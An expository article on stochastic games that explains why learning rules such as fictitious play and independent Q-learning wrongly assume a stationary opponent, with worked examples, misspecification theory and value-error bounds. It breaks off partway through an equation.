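# Assuming a Stationary Opponent in Stochastic Games: Why the Model Is Wrong When the Opponent Learns, and What It Costs

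## Stochastic games and the stationary model of an opponent

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a repeated interaction in an environment that changes with the players' actions. At every stage the environment is in one of several states. The players act at the same time, and their joint action determines what each player earns now and how likely each state is at the next stage. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists use it to model firms that compete over many periods. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, use it to model vehicles in traffic and robots in a warehouse.

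A player who does not know how an opponent will act has to estimate it. A common method starts from the stationarity assumption, which is that the opponent follows a fixed but unknown rule in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state. The player can then estimate these probabilities by counting past actions. If the opponent has cooperated in nine of twelve visits to a state, the estimated probability of cooperation on the next visit is three quarters. The assumption is hard to justify when the opponent is also learning, but much of the theory of learning in games still uses it because it makes a very hard problem tractable.

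### The game

A two-player discounted stochastic game has five ingredients:

- a finite set $S$ of states;
- a finite set of actions for each player, $A^1$ and $A^2$;
- a stage payoff $r^i(s,a^1,a^2)$ for each player $i$, which depends on the state and on both actions;
- transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1.

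Player $i$ tries to maximise the expected value of $\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r^i(s_k,a_k)$, where $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and the joint action at stage $k$. A payoff one stage later is worth $\gamma$ times as much as the same payoff now. We can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the game ends after each stage. Shapley's original model was similar, with a positive probability of stopping at every step, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*. The players see the state before they act and each other's actions afterwards.

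Most of the difficulty lies in the continuation payoff, which is the discounted amount a player expects to earn from the next stage onwards. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, gave the example of firms competing for a market, where each period's game depends, partly by chance, on the previous game and what the firms did in it. Each firm has to weigh this period's result against the situation it will probably face in the next.

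A game with two states is enough to show the trade-off. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, two players meet in either a rich or a poor state and play a prisoner's dilemma in both. A player who cooperates gives up 1 to give the other a benefit, which is larger in the rich state. In one version, the next state is rich if both players cooperate and poor otherwise. The example here uses a benefit of 3 in the rich state and 2 in the poor one, and adds a discount factor of 0.8, which the paper does not use. Mutual cooperation then earns each player 2 in the rich state and 1 in the poor state, while mutual defection earns 0 in both. A lone defector earns 3 in the rich state and 2 in the poor one, and a lone cooperator loses 1 in either. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 more at the current stage, whatever the other does, but any defection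 puts both players in the poor state at the next stage.

### Stationary, Markov and history-dependent strategies

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and it may use more or less of the past. Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* defines strategies in terms of the history, which is the full record of states and joint actions up to the current stage. A history-dependent strategy may assign different action probabilities after every history, as in "cooperate until the other player has defected twice, then defect forever". A Markov strategy depends only on the current state and the stage number, as in "cooperate in the rich state for the first fifty stages and defect from then on". A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, as in "cooperate with probability 0.75 in the rich state and 0.1 in the poor state".

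Each class contains the simpler ones, but strategies in the larger classes can take far more numbers to specify. In the two-state game, a stationary strategy is two numbers, and a Markov strategy is two numbers for every date. A history-dependent strategy can prescribe a separate probability for each history. With four joint actions at each stage, there are $4^{10}$ possible histories, more than a million, after ten stages from a given starting state. A learner cannot estimate these probabilities one by one, because it will see only one of the histories.

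### What remains when the opponent is stationary

Call player 1 the learner and player 2 the opponent, and suppose the opponent plays a stationary strategy $\pi^2$, with $\pi^2(a^2\mid s)$ the probability of action $a^2$ in state $s$. The learner can average the opponent out of the game:

$$\bar r(s,a^1)=\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,r^1(s,a^1,a^2),\qquad \bar p(s'\mid s,a^1)=\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2).$$

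When the opponent plays a fixed stationary strategy, the expected payoff and the chance of each next state depend only on the current state and the learner's own action. The learner therefore faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker in a changing environment. More generally, Neyman states in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that when all the other players choose fixed stationary strategies, the remaining player faces an MDP.

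This is a large simplification, because finite discounted MDPs are well understood. Neyman proves Blackwell's classical result that such a process has a deterministic stationary strategy that is optimal from every starting state. The proof also gives a method for finding one, which starts with any guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the largest attainable sum of the current payoff and the discounted guess for the next state. If two sets of guesses differ by at most $d$, their replacements differ by at most $\gamma d$, so the guesses converge to the same values wherever they start. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives an optimal strategy. This strategy is optimal among all strategies, including history-dependent ones, so a learner that knows $\pi^2$ gains nothing from memory against a stationary opponent. If the opponent's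 strategy depended on the date, the learner would have to treat the date as part of the state, and if it depended on the history, the learner might have to carry the whole history.

For learning it helps to keep the opponent's action visible rather than average it away. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, do this with a Q-function, which gives the value of each joint action in each state. For the learner it satisfies

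$$Q^1(s,a^1,a^2)=r^1(s,a^1,a^2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2)\,v^1(s'),$$

$$v^1(s')=\max_{b^1}\sum_{b^2}\pi^2(b^2\mid s')\,Q^1(s',b^1,b^2).$$

The first line adds the stage payoff to the discounted continuation payoff. In the second line, the learner chooses its best action against $\pi^2$ in the next state. Since $Q^1$ appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point equation, and for a given $\pi^2$ it has exactly one solution, by the same shrinking argument as before. We can then view the players at each state as playing a one-shot game with $Q^1$ as the learner's payoffs, which Sayin and colleagues call the auxiliary stage game.

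Take the opponent who cooperates with probability 0.75 in the rich state and 0.1 in the poor one. Solving the equation gives the learner a value of 3.625 in the rich state and 1 in the poor state, and the following Q-function:

| State | Learner's action | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Expected value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rich | Cooperate | 4.9 | −0.2 | 3.625 |
| Rich | Defect | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.05 |
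| Poor | Cooperate | 3.9 | −0.2 | 0.21 |
| Poor | Defect | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The best reply is to cooperate in the rich state and defect in the poor one. Cooperating always lowers the current stage's payoff by 1, but in the rich state it also gives a 75% chance of staying there, which adds $0.8\times 0.75\times(3.625-1)$, or about 1.58, in expected future payoff. In the poor state, the opponent cooperates too rarely for the expected gain from trying to reach the rich state to exceed the immediate loss. This calculation uses only two numbers about the opponent and applies them to every future stage as well as the current one.

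### Stationary equilibria

Assuming a stationary opponent is also attractive because the assumption is correct when both players play a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

Such equilibria exist under broad conditions. Shapley proved this for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Fink extended the result to any finite number of players with any payoffs, and Takahashi (1964) proved an extension the same year in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*. The two cases need different mathematics, as the short modern proofs in Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* show. In a zero-sum game each auxiliary game has a single value, so one can guess the values of the states, solve the auxiliary games to update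 them, and repeat. The errors shrink by a constant factor each time, just as in an MDP. With general payoffs an auxiliary game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so this iteration is no longer available. The proof instead uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that there is a profile of stationary strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, but it does not show how to find one.

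A stochastic game can have more than one stationary equilibrium. In the two-state game, both players always defecting is a stationary equilibrium, which earns them 0. Both cooperating in the rich state and defecting in the poor one is another. Starting in the rich state, this second pair of strategies earns each player 2 at every stage, for a discounted total of 10. A player who defects there gets 3 once and then nothing, because the game stays in the poor state from then on. Although the strategies depend only on the current state, they can still punish a defection because the state reflects some of the past play.

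The theorem's conditions matter too. Some discounted games with a continuum of states have no stationary equilibrium, and when players care about the long-run average payoff instead of a discounted sum, near-optimal play may have to depend on the entire history. In finite discounted games, at least, both players could be correct at the same time in modeling the other as stationary.

### Fictitious play

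Fictitious play, the best-known learning rule that assumes a stationary opponent, is older than stochastic games. Brown proposed it in 1951 as a method for finding the value of a zero-sum game. The name comes from the idea that one player could run the process alone, as a thought experiment. In the usual form today, two players repeatedly play a game with a single state. Each records how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the other's mixed strategy (the probabilities with which it chooses each action), and plays a best reply to that strategy.

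A player does not need to store the whole record. Write $\hat\pi^2_k$ for the learner's belief before round $k$, counting rounds from zero, and treat the observed action $a^2_k$ as a list with 1 for the action played and 0 for the others. Then

$$\hat\pi^2_{k+1}=\hat\pi^2_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\left(a^2_k-\hat\pi^2_k\right).$$

The belief moves towards the latest action by a step that shrinks as evidence accumulates. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins otherwise. In this example, both players open with heads, and an indifferent player repeats its last action.

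| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | 1's belief that 2 plays heads, afterwards | 2's belief that 1 plays heads, afterwards |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 7 | Tails | Tails | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| 8 | Tails | Heads | 1/4 | 3/8 |

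Player 1 switches to tails in round 4, but player 2 does not respond until round 8 because three early heads still count in the average. The average gives every observation equal weight, which is correct for estimating a fixed probability because the order of the observations then carries no information.

Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown originally had the players update in turn, so one of them replied to a record that already included the other's newest move. Simultaneous updating became standard later, partly because it treats the players symmetrically. The difference can matter because two simultaneous learners who start out miscoordinated in a two-action coordination game both switch and miscoordinate again.

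The extension to a stochastic game keeps a separate belief for each state. When the game visits state $s$, the learner revises only its belief for that state:

$$\hat\pi^2_{k+1}(s)=\hat\pi^2_k(s)+\alpha_{c}\left(a^2_k-\hat\pi^2_k(s)\right),$$

where $c$ counts the visits to $s$ and the step size $\alpha_c$ shrinks as they mount up. A learner who has seen nine cooperations in twelve visits to the rich state and one in ten visits to the poor state, and who weighs the visits equally, arrives at the 0.75 and 0.1 of the earlier example. It pools visits from quite different dates, whatever led up to them. Under the stationarity assumption none of that matters.

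Unlike in a single-state game, the learner cannot know its payoffs from the start, because the relevant payoffs are the Q-values, which depend on the opponent's future play. The learner therefore keeps a second belief, $\hat Q^1$, about the Q-values and moves it step by step towards the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation, with its current belief about the opponent in place of $\pi^2$. At each stage it plays the action that is best given both beliefs. Sayin and colleagues update the Q-values more slowly than the beliefs about strategy, and this difference in speed matters for convergence.

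### The same assumption without a model of the opponent

Many learners never form a belief about the opponent at all. An independent Q-learner keeps one number $q(s,a^1)$ for each state and each of its own actions. After taking action $a^1$ in state $s$, receiving payoff $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates

$$q(s,a^1)\leftarrow q(s,a^1)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{b^1}q(s',b^1)-q(s,a^1)\right).$$

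The opponent appears nowhere in this rule. The learner need not observe the opponent's actions, or even know that there is an opponent.

The learner's averaging assumes a stationary opponent. Each update moves $q(s,a^1)$ towards a noisy sample of the current payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. Averaging these samples makes sense if they come from the same distribution, which requires the expected payoff and the transition probabilities for a given state and action to stay constant. These are $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ from the reduction to an MDP, and both depend on $\pi^2$. If the opponent plays a stationary strategy, they are constant, and the estimates converge to the right values under the usual conditions (the learner keeps trying every action in every state, with suitably shrinking steps). Against the opponent in the two-state example, the estimates would converge to the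 last column of the first table, which is 3.625 and 3.05 in the rich state and 0.21 and 1 in the poor one. If the opponent changes its strategy, $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ will in general change too, and the learner will be averaging samples from different problems. Unlike a fictitious player, it has no explicit estimate of the opponent that it could check against recent play. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) make the general point in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that classical reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment with no adaptive agents in it.

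### The case for fictitious play

People who work on fictitious play know that its assumption of a stationary opponent is doubtful. Ozdaglar and colleagues write that the players make it "erroneously", and Sayin (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, calls it "possibly erroneous". They defend fictitious play by pointing to its properties. Ozdaglar and colleagues, following the economists Fudenberg and Levine, list three for the one-state case, and Sayin and colleagues carry them over to stochastic games.

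The learner does not need to know the opponent's payoffs, or whether the game is zero-sum, cooperative or something in between, because it responds only to what the opponent does. This is an advantage over methods such as Minimax-Q, which computes values as if the opponent's interests were exactly opposed to the learner's and so suits only zero-sum games.

Fictitious play also does as well as possible, in the long run, against an opponent whose strategy is asymptotically stationary. This includes an opponent who experiments for a thousand rounds and then settles on a fixed strategy, because the early rounds count for less and less in the average. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how much the learner loses in the meantime. A second fictitious player may not be asymptotically stationary. In the matching-pennies rounds above, for example, each player switches outright from one action to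 the other.

Finally, if the process converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Suppose that in a game with one state, both players' beliefs converge. If an action is not a best reply to the limiting belief, then from some round on it is not a best reply to the current belief either, so the player stops choosing it and its share of the record falls to zero. The limiting frequencies therefore contain only best replies to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium. Only the beliefs have to converge, and the actions may never settle. In matching pennies, the frequencies approach one half for each player, but the players keep switching between heads and tails in longer and longer runs.

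## Why a learning opponent does not fit the model

A player with a fixed strategy would not produce those lengthening runs. Someone who shows heads or tails at random, with equal probability, switches about every second round however long the game has gone on. So when two players both use fictitious play, each player's model excludes the way the other behaves. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

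### What misspecification means

A learner's model is a set of hypotheses about how its data arise. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, write $Q$ for the true probability distribution of the data and $Q_\theta$ for the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$. The model is correctly specified if $Q$ is one of the $Q_\theta$, and misspecified if it is not. Under the stationarity assumption, each hypothesis is a stationary strategy $\pi^2$. The opponent's actual rule, $\sigma^2$, may use the whole history $h_k$ up to stage $k$. The learner's model is correctly specified if a single stationary strategy satisfies

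$$\sigma^2(a^2\mid h_k)=\pi^2(a^2\mid s_k)$$

for every action and every history that can occur in play. Otherwise it is misspecified.

A learner can also be wrong about a stationary opponent because of sampling noise or a bad starting estimate, but both errors fade with enough data because the true probability is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the opponent shows heads with a fixed probability of 0.6. After ten rounds the learner may well have seen seven heads, or four, but after a thousand rounds the observed frequency will usually be within about 0.03 of the truth. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a version of fictitious play in which a player gives each of the opponent's actions an initial weight and adds 1 to that weight whenever the action occurs. With initial weights of 1 on heads and 9 on tails, the learner's first estimate of the probability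 of heads is 0.1. After 600 heads in a thousand rounds, the estimate is 601/1010, or 0.595.

More data do not repair a misspecified model. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for heads. Using Bayes' rule, it becomes practically certain of 0.6, the hypothesis that fits best. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, it swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Growing confidence therefore does not show that the model is right. Good predictions do not show it either, because an agent with a misspecified model cannot learn the true process even if it predicts perfectly, as *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) points out.

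Not observing the state is a separate difficulty. A driver may know how other drivers behave when they are in a hurry and when they are not, without knowing whether the driver ahead is in a hurry. The set of hypotheses is correct, and the driver can keep a probability for each hidden state and update it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) also lists partial observability and non-stationarity as distinct challenges. A learning opponent presents both, because her beliefs change and the learner does not see them.

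### The argument and its premises

The argument that the stationary model is wrong about a learning opponent has these premises:

- The learner considers only stationary strategies.
- The opponent revises her strategy in the light of data.
- Those data include the learner's own actions.

So her actions in a given state depend on what happened earlier, including what the learner did. A stationary strategy gives each action in a state the same probability regardless of history, so the learner's hypotheses don't include her true rule unless she has stopped changing.

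A player who uses fictitious play behaves as if only stationary strategies were possible. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, note that such a player's beliefs are those of a Bayesian who thinks the rival uses the same unknown mixed strategy in every round, independently of the past. The Bayesian's prior must be a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to starting with some imaginary observations. Fudenberg and Levine add that the main results depend on treating the environment as stationary, not on this form of prior.

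The premise is less true of learners that favour recent data. *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter* (Smyrnakis, 2018) proposes a variant of fictitious play in which players assume that an opponent's inclination towards each action drifts at random from round to round. Such a learner allows for change over time, but the drift in its model does not depend on its own actions.

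The opponent's learning matters only if it changes what she does. In a single-state prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives the higher payoff, so an opponent using fictitious play defects every round even as she updates her beliefs, and the stationary model fits her perfectly. The model also fits an opponent who randomises with fixed probabilities. Single-agent learning methods are enough against such an opponent, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017).

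Her data also need not come from this particular learner. Fudenberg and Kreps imagine five thousand players in each role, matched at random, who rarely meet the same rival twice and do not know how their current rival has acted before. A player's actions then have almost no effect on how her later rivals play. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011) note that experimenters commonly use a similar arrangement, in which each subject sees only the outcomes of their own matches. A large population gives a player good reason to ignore her own influence, but weaker reason to treat the frequencies as constant, because the whole population may be learning and shifting together. This defence of the stationary model is also harder to use in a stochastic game, where the state carries over from one stage to the next and the same players usually stay in the game together.

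The remaining exception is an opponent who has stopped changing. Fudenberg and Kreps show that once two fictitious players reach a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each action is the only best reply to the other, they play it forever. From then on, the stationary model predicts the opponent's actions correctly, but she would still react if the learner did something else. In their example, the learner chooses a row and the opponent, a fictitious player, chooses a column. Each cell gives the learner's payoff first.

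| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row 2 earns the learner 1 more than row 1 against either column, so a learner that assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed will choose row 2. She will then settle on column 1, and the learner will earn 2 per round. If the learner keeps playing row 1 instead, she moves to column 2 once row 1 makes up more than a third of her record, and the learner then earns 3 per round. After 100 rounds of row 2, this takes 51 rounds of row 1. No amount of data would lead the learner to try it, because row 2 is better against every stationary strategy. The learner's model correctly predicts her play while the learner stays with row 2, but it misses that she would change columns if the learner played row 1 for long enough.

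### Change over time and reaction to the learner

The stationary model assumes that the opponent's strategy neither changes over time nor responds to the learner, and an opponent can violate either assumption alone. She might show heads with probability 0.2 for fifty rounds and 0.8 after that. Nothing the learner does affects this schedule, and a learner who discards old data will soon have a good estimate of the new probability. Or she might copy the learner's previous action in every round. This rule never changes, but discarding old data does not help, because her next action depends on what the learner has just done.

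A learning opponent usually combines the two, since she changes over time in response to what she sees. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use the term endogenous non-stationarity for cases where other agents adapt to a policy once it is in use, and so change the transition probabilities or rewards it faces. They list two separate assumptions that this violates, that the process generating the data is independent of the learner's policy and that the distribution stays the same.

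We can see both failures in thirteen rounds of matching pennies. The learner wants to match, and the opponent, who uses fictitious play, wants to mismatch. The opponent opens with heads and repeats her last action when she is indifferent. The learner plays an arbitrary sequence of three tails, six heads and four tails.

| Rounds | Learner | Opponent | Learner's heads and tails so far | Learner's estimate that she shows heads next |
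|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1–3 | Tails | Heads | 0 and 3 | 1 |
| 4–7 | Heads | Heads | 4 and 3 | 1 |
| 8–9 | Heads | Tails | 6 and 3 | 0.78 |
| 10 | Tails | Tails | 6 and 4 | 0.70 |
| 11–13 | Tails | Tails | 6 and 7 | 0.54 |

After ten rounds she has seen six heads and four tails from the learner. She expects heads, so in round 11 she shows tails with certainty. The learner has seen seven heads and three tails from her, and estimates her probability of heads at 0.70. After three more tails from the learner, she has seen more tails than heads, so in round 14 she shows heads with certainty. Her true probability of heads has risen from 0 to 1, while the learner's estimate has fallen to 0.54.

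Now suppose that the learner shows heads in rounds 11 to 13 instead. The opponent still shows tails in those rounds, so the learner has the same record of her actions and the same estimate of 0.54. But she has now seen nine heads and four tails, and in round 14 she shows tails with certainty. Giving more weight to her recent actions would not help the learner tell the two cases apart, because her first 13 actions are the same in both. Up to that point, the cases differ only in the learner's own actions, which the stationary model does not use.

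Reactions can also be deliberate. İşeri and Bayraktar (2026), in *The Learning Approach to Games*, describe a similar game with two states, in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader by being in the same state. The evader may start to appear more often in one state so that the pursuer learns to go there, and then avoid that state.

### What counts as the state

The opponent in matching pennies follows a fixed rule that the stationary model misses. Her two counts determine her next action, with her last action breaking ties. If we add the counts and her last action to the state, her strategy becomes stationary, so whether a strategy is stationary depends on what the state includes. In the enlarged game, the learner faces an MDP in which showing tails adds 1 to the opponent's count of tails, and it can plan for that as for any other change of state.

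In matching pennies the learner could do this, because the opponent's data are the learner's own past actions. But it would have to know that she uses fictitious play, what her initial weights were and what her payoffs are, and it usually knows none of these. In a stochastic game she may also keep Q-value estimates, which depend on her payoffs and on how fast she updates, and the learner sees only her actions. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), each agent should in principle keep a belief over the joint state and the other agents' policies, or equivalently over their individual histories. A learner that does this no longer has a misspecified model, but it has to infer a state it cannot observe.

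The enlarged state space is also enormous. Suppose a game has ten states, the learner has three actions, and play has visited each state 100 times. There are 5,151 ways to divide 100 visits among three actions, so the opponent's counts alone could be in any of $5151^{10}$ combinations, or about $10^{37}$. Her estimated Q-values are real numbers, so they add infinitely many possibilities. If she uses a neural network, what she has learned is stored in millions of parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that feeding one network's parameters into another takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and that the parameters describe behaviour poorly, partly because different parameters can produce the same behaviour.

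Including the opponent's counts in the state also creates a problem that more computing power would not solve. Counting works because the learner returns to the same state many times, but the opponent's counts only go up, so the game never returns to the same enlarged state. Matching pennies is an exception because only the difference between her two counts matters, and that difference can recur. In most games, the learner would have to generalise from similar states, which requires some idea of how the opponent learns.

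### Exchangeable beliefs

One defence of counting is that it is rational for a player with certain beliefs about the opponent's actions. A player's beliefs are exchangeable if the player considers any two sequences of actions with the same counts equally likely. By de Finetti's theorem, having exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence is equivalent to believing that each action is an independent draw from a fixed but unknown distribution. If the player also has a Dirichlet prior over that distribution, updating by Bayes' rule gives the estimates used in fictitious play.

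This shows that counting is consistent with a coherent set of beliefs, but not that those beliefs suit a learning opponent. In the matching-pennies example, the opponent shows seven heads followed by six tails. There are 1,716 ways to order seven heads and six tails, and exchangeable beliefs make them all equally likely. Only two of them contain a single switch, so the learner's beliefs make such a sequence very unlikely. But the learner cannot learn from the order, because each of its hypotheses also makes all the orderings equally likely. Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses that had some to begin with, and the learner gave none to the possibility that the opponent reacts to the learner's actions.

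Fudenberg and Levine defend the assumption more modestly, as "a reasonable first hypothesis in many situations", and do not expect players to keep it when it obviously fails. That seems right, but fictitious play does not include the test a player would need to reject the assumption, or another model to replace it.

### Two learners who make each other's model false

Suppose that both players use fictitious play. When player 1's estimate of player 2's strategy moves far enough, player 1's best reply changes, so player 2 was wrong to model player 1's strategy as fixed. Player 1's model of player 2 is wrong in the same way once player 2's best reply changes. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that players who all use fictitious play have the wrong model of the world unless they start at a steady state.

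They illustrate this with an example from Fudenberg and Kreps. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Each starts with a weight of 1 on the other playing A and $\sqrt2$ on the other playing B. Both expect B, so both choose A. This raises the weight on A to 2, so both now expect A and choose B, and they alternate forever. Each player's estimate approaches one half, so either action looks worth about one half, yet both earn 0 in every round. Each could predict the other perfectly by noticing that the other never repeats an action, but any stationary strategy that uses both actions can repeat one.

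Fudenberg and Kreps see an "internal inconsistency" in players assuming that their rivals play fixed strategies, since it is unclear why players should think their rivals are so different from themselves. They find it more plausible for a player to believe that its rivals will eventually settle down, especially if the player then settles down too. But each player must still assume that the others settle down sooner than it does.

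The general theory of players with misspecified models largely sets this problem aside. In the learning model of *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014), each player may have a wrong model of the game but believes that the environment is stationary. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge in a footnote that the environment need not be stationary when there are several players, and that they ignore how a player's actions affect the others' future play.

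### Non-stationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn in a shared environment, usually start from single-agent algorithms. They call the environment non-stationary, or say the learner faces a moving target, because what each agent needs to learn changes as the others learn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the usual convergence proofs then no longer apply and that independent learners may fail to converge. Independent learners still often do well enough in practice. A later survey with the same main title, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), stresses that the changes come from the other agents' structured learning, not from random noise that would be easy to approximate.

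Lin and colleagues express non-stationarity in terms of payoffs. Let $J^1(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the learner's expected discounted payoff, and let $\pi^2_k$ be the opponent's strategy after $k$ updates. Then in general

$$J^1(\pi^1,\pi^2_k)\neq J^1(\pi^1,\pi^2_{k+1}),$$

even though the learner's strategy and the rules of the game are the same on both sides. Against the opponent in the two-state game described earlier, the learner's best reply is worth 3.625 from the rich state. If she switches to defecting always, the same strategy is worth −1. Lin and colleagues call such changes policy drift.

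*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which an independent learner's environment is not Markovian, meaning that the current state and the learner's own action are not enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. This is different from an environment that simply changes with the date, which the word "non-stationary" can suggest. To state the conditions, the paper introduces the ideas of divergent learning paths and of whether an agent can observe the effects of the others' actions.

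The two versions of the matching-pennies example show why both ideas matter. The game has only one state, so the learner is in the same state before round 14 in both versions, but the opponent has learned different things in each and is about to act differently. This difference affects the learner because its payoff depends on her action. If her actions affected nothing the learner could observe, her learning would not change its environment.

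A list of the opponent's moves by round number would accurately describe the rounds actually played, with heads in rounds 1 to 7, tails in rounds 8 to 13 and heads in round 14. But it would be wrong about round 14 if the learner had shown heads in rounds 11 to 13. A learner that allows the opponent's strategy to drift with time can follow such changes after they happen, but it still can't work out which changes its own moves will cause.

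## How the assumption biases estimates of future payoff

A learner chooses between actions partly by estimating the future payoff of each. If its model of the opponent is wrong, those estimates are wrong even when the learner knows the rules of the game exactly.

### Tracking error and influence error

The opponent's internal state, $z$, is everything she has learned so far. For a fictitious player, $z$ consists of her counts and Q-value estimates. It determines how she would act now in each state of the game, which we write as a stationary strategy $\pi_z$. After the players act and the game moves to state $s'$, she updates $z$ to $z'$.

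To compare like with like, fix a stationary strategy $\pi^1$ for the learner and ask what it is worth. Its true value satisfies

$$V(s,z)=\sum_{a^1,a^2}\pi^1(a^1\mid s)\,\pi_z(a^2\mid s)\Big[r^1(s,a^1,a^2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2)\,V(s',z')\Big].$$

The continuation payoff $V(s',z')$ depends on the next state and on what the opponent will have learned by then. The learner's estimate, $\hat v(s')$, depends on the next state alone, because the learner uses its current belief $\hat\pi^2$ for every future stage. Now let $v_z(s')$ be the value of the same strategy if the opponent kept $\pi_z$ forever. Then

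$$\hat v(s')-V(s',z')=\underbrace{\hat v(s')-v_z(s')}_{\text{tracking error}}+\underbrace{v_z(s')-V(s',z')}_{\text{influence error}}.$$

A positive error means the learner is too optimistic. Tracking error includes ordinary sampling noise and the error from using data collected when the opponent played differently. Influence error arises because the opponent will keep responding to what the learner does. If the opponent also changes her play on a schedule of her own, those changes count toward tracking error, and $v_z$ should follow the schedule.

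The learner sees only payoffs, so it cannot easily tell the two errors apart. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) attributes the bias in agents' estimates to the difficulty of telling whether a change in reward comes from an agent's own actions or from the others' new policies.

Either error can occur alone. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Kreps, the opponent has settled on column 1 after 100 rounds of row 2. The learner predicts her play perfectly, so there is no tracking error. But it assumes that playing row 1 forever would earn 1 per round, when in fact she would move to column 2 after 51 rounds and the learner would then earn 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner values row 1 at 100. Its true value is about 220, and row 2 is worth 200. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mistake hardly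 matters, because the estimate is 10 and the true value is 10.09. Influence error depends on how quickly the opponent reacts compared with how far ahead the learner looks.

### How far a small error can grow

Tracking error can be much larger than the error about the opponent that causes it. In the two-state game, suppose the opponent's probability of cooperating in the rich state has dropped from 0.75 to 0.65. A learner that still believes the probability is 0.75 cooperates in the rich state and values that state at 3.625, but the true value of its strategy there is 2.56. At a single stage, the drop in cooperation lowers the expected payoff by only $0.1\times 3=0.3$. The rest of the gap comes from later stages, because each defection also moves the game to the poor state, and the learner repeats its mistake at every stage that it remains in the rich one. The learner also chooses the wrong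 action, since defecting in the rich state is now worth 2.75.

We can bound the error in general. Suppose all stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so that no strategy is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose also that after every history the opponent's action probabilities are within total variation distance $e$ of the learner's belief. With two actions, this distance is the difference in the probability of one of them. Let $D$ be the largest gap, over all histories, between the true and estimated values of a given strategy.

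For each action the opponent might take, the learner predicts a stage payoff plus a discounted future value, which together lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Averaging these predictions with slightly wrong probabilities shifts the result by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The future values are themselves wrong by at most $D$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma D$. Therefore

$$D\le\frac{e}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

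With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=0.01$, the learner can misjudge a strategy's value by up to 1, out of a maximum possible value of 10. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because an unexpected action can happen at any stage and can change everything that follows.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning about acting on an imperfect model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual argument counts some errors more than once. Once a wrong prediction has sent the game down a different path, it cannot do so again. Their exact bound, applied here, is

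$$D\le\frac{e}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-e))},$$

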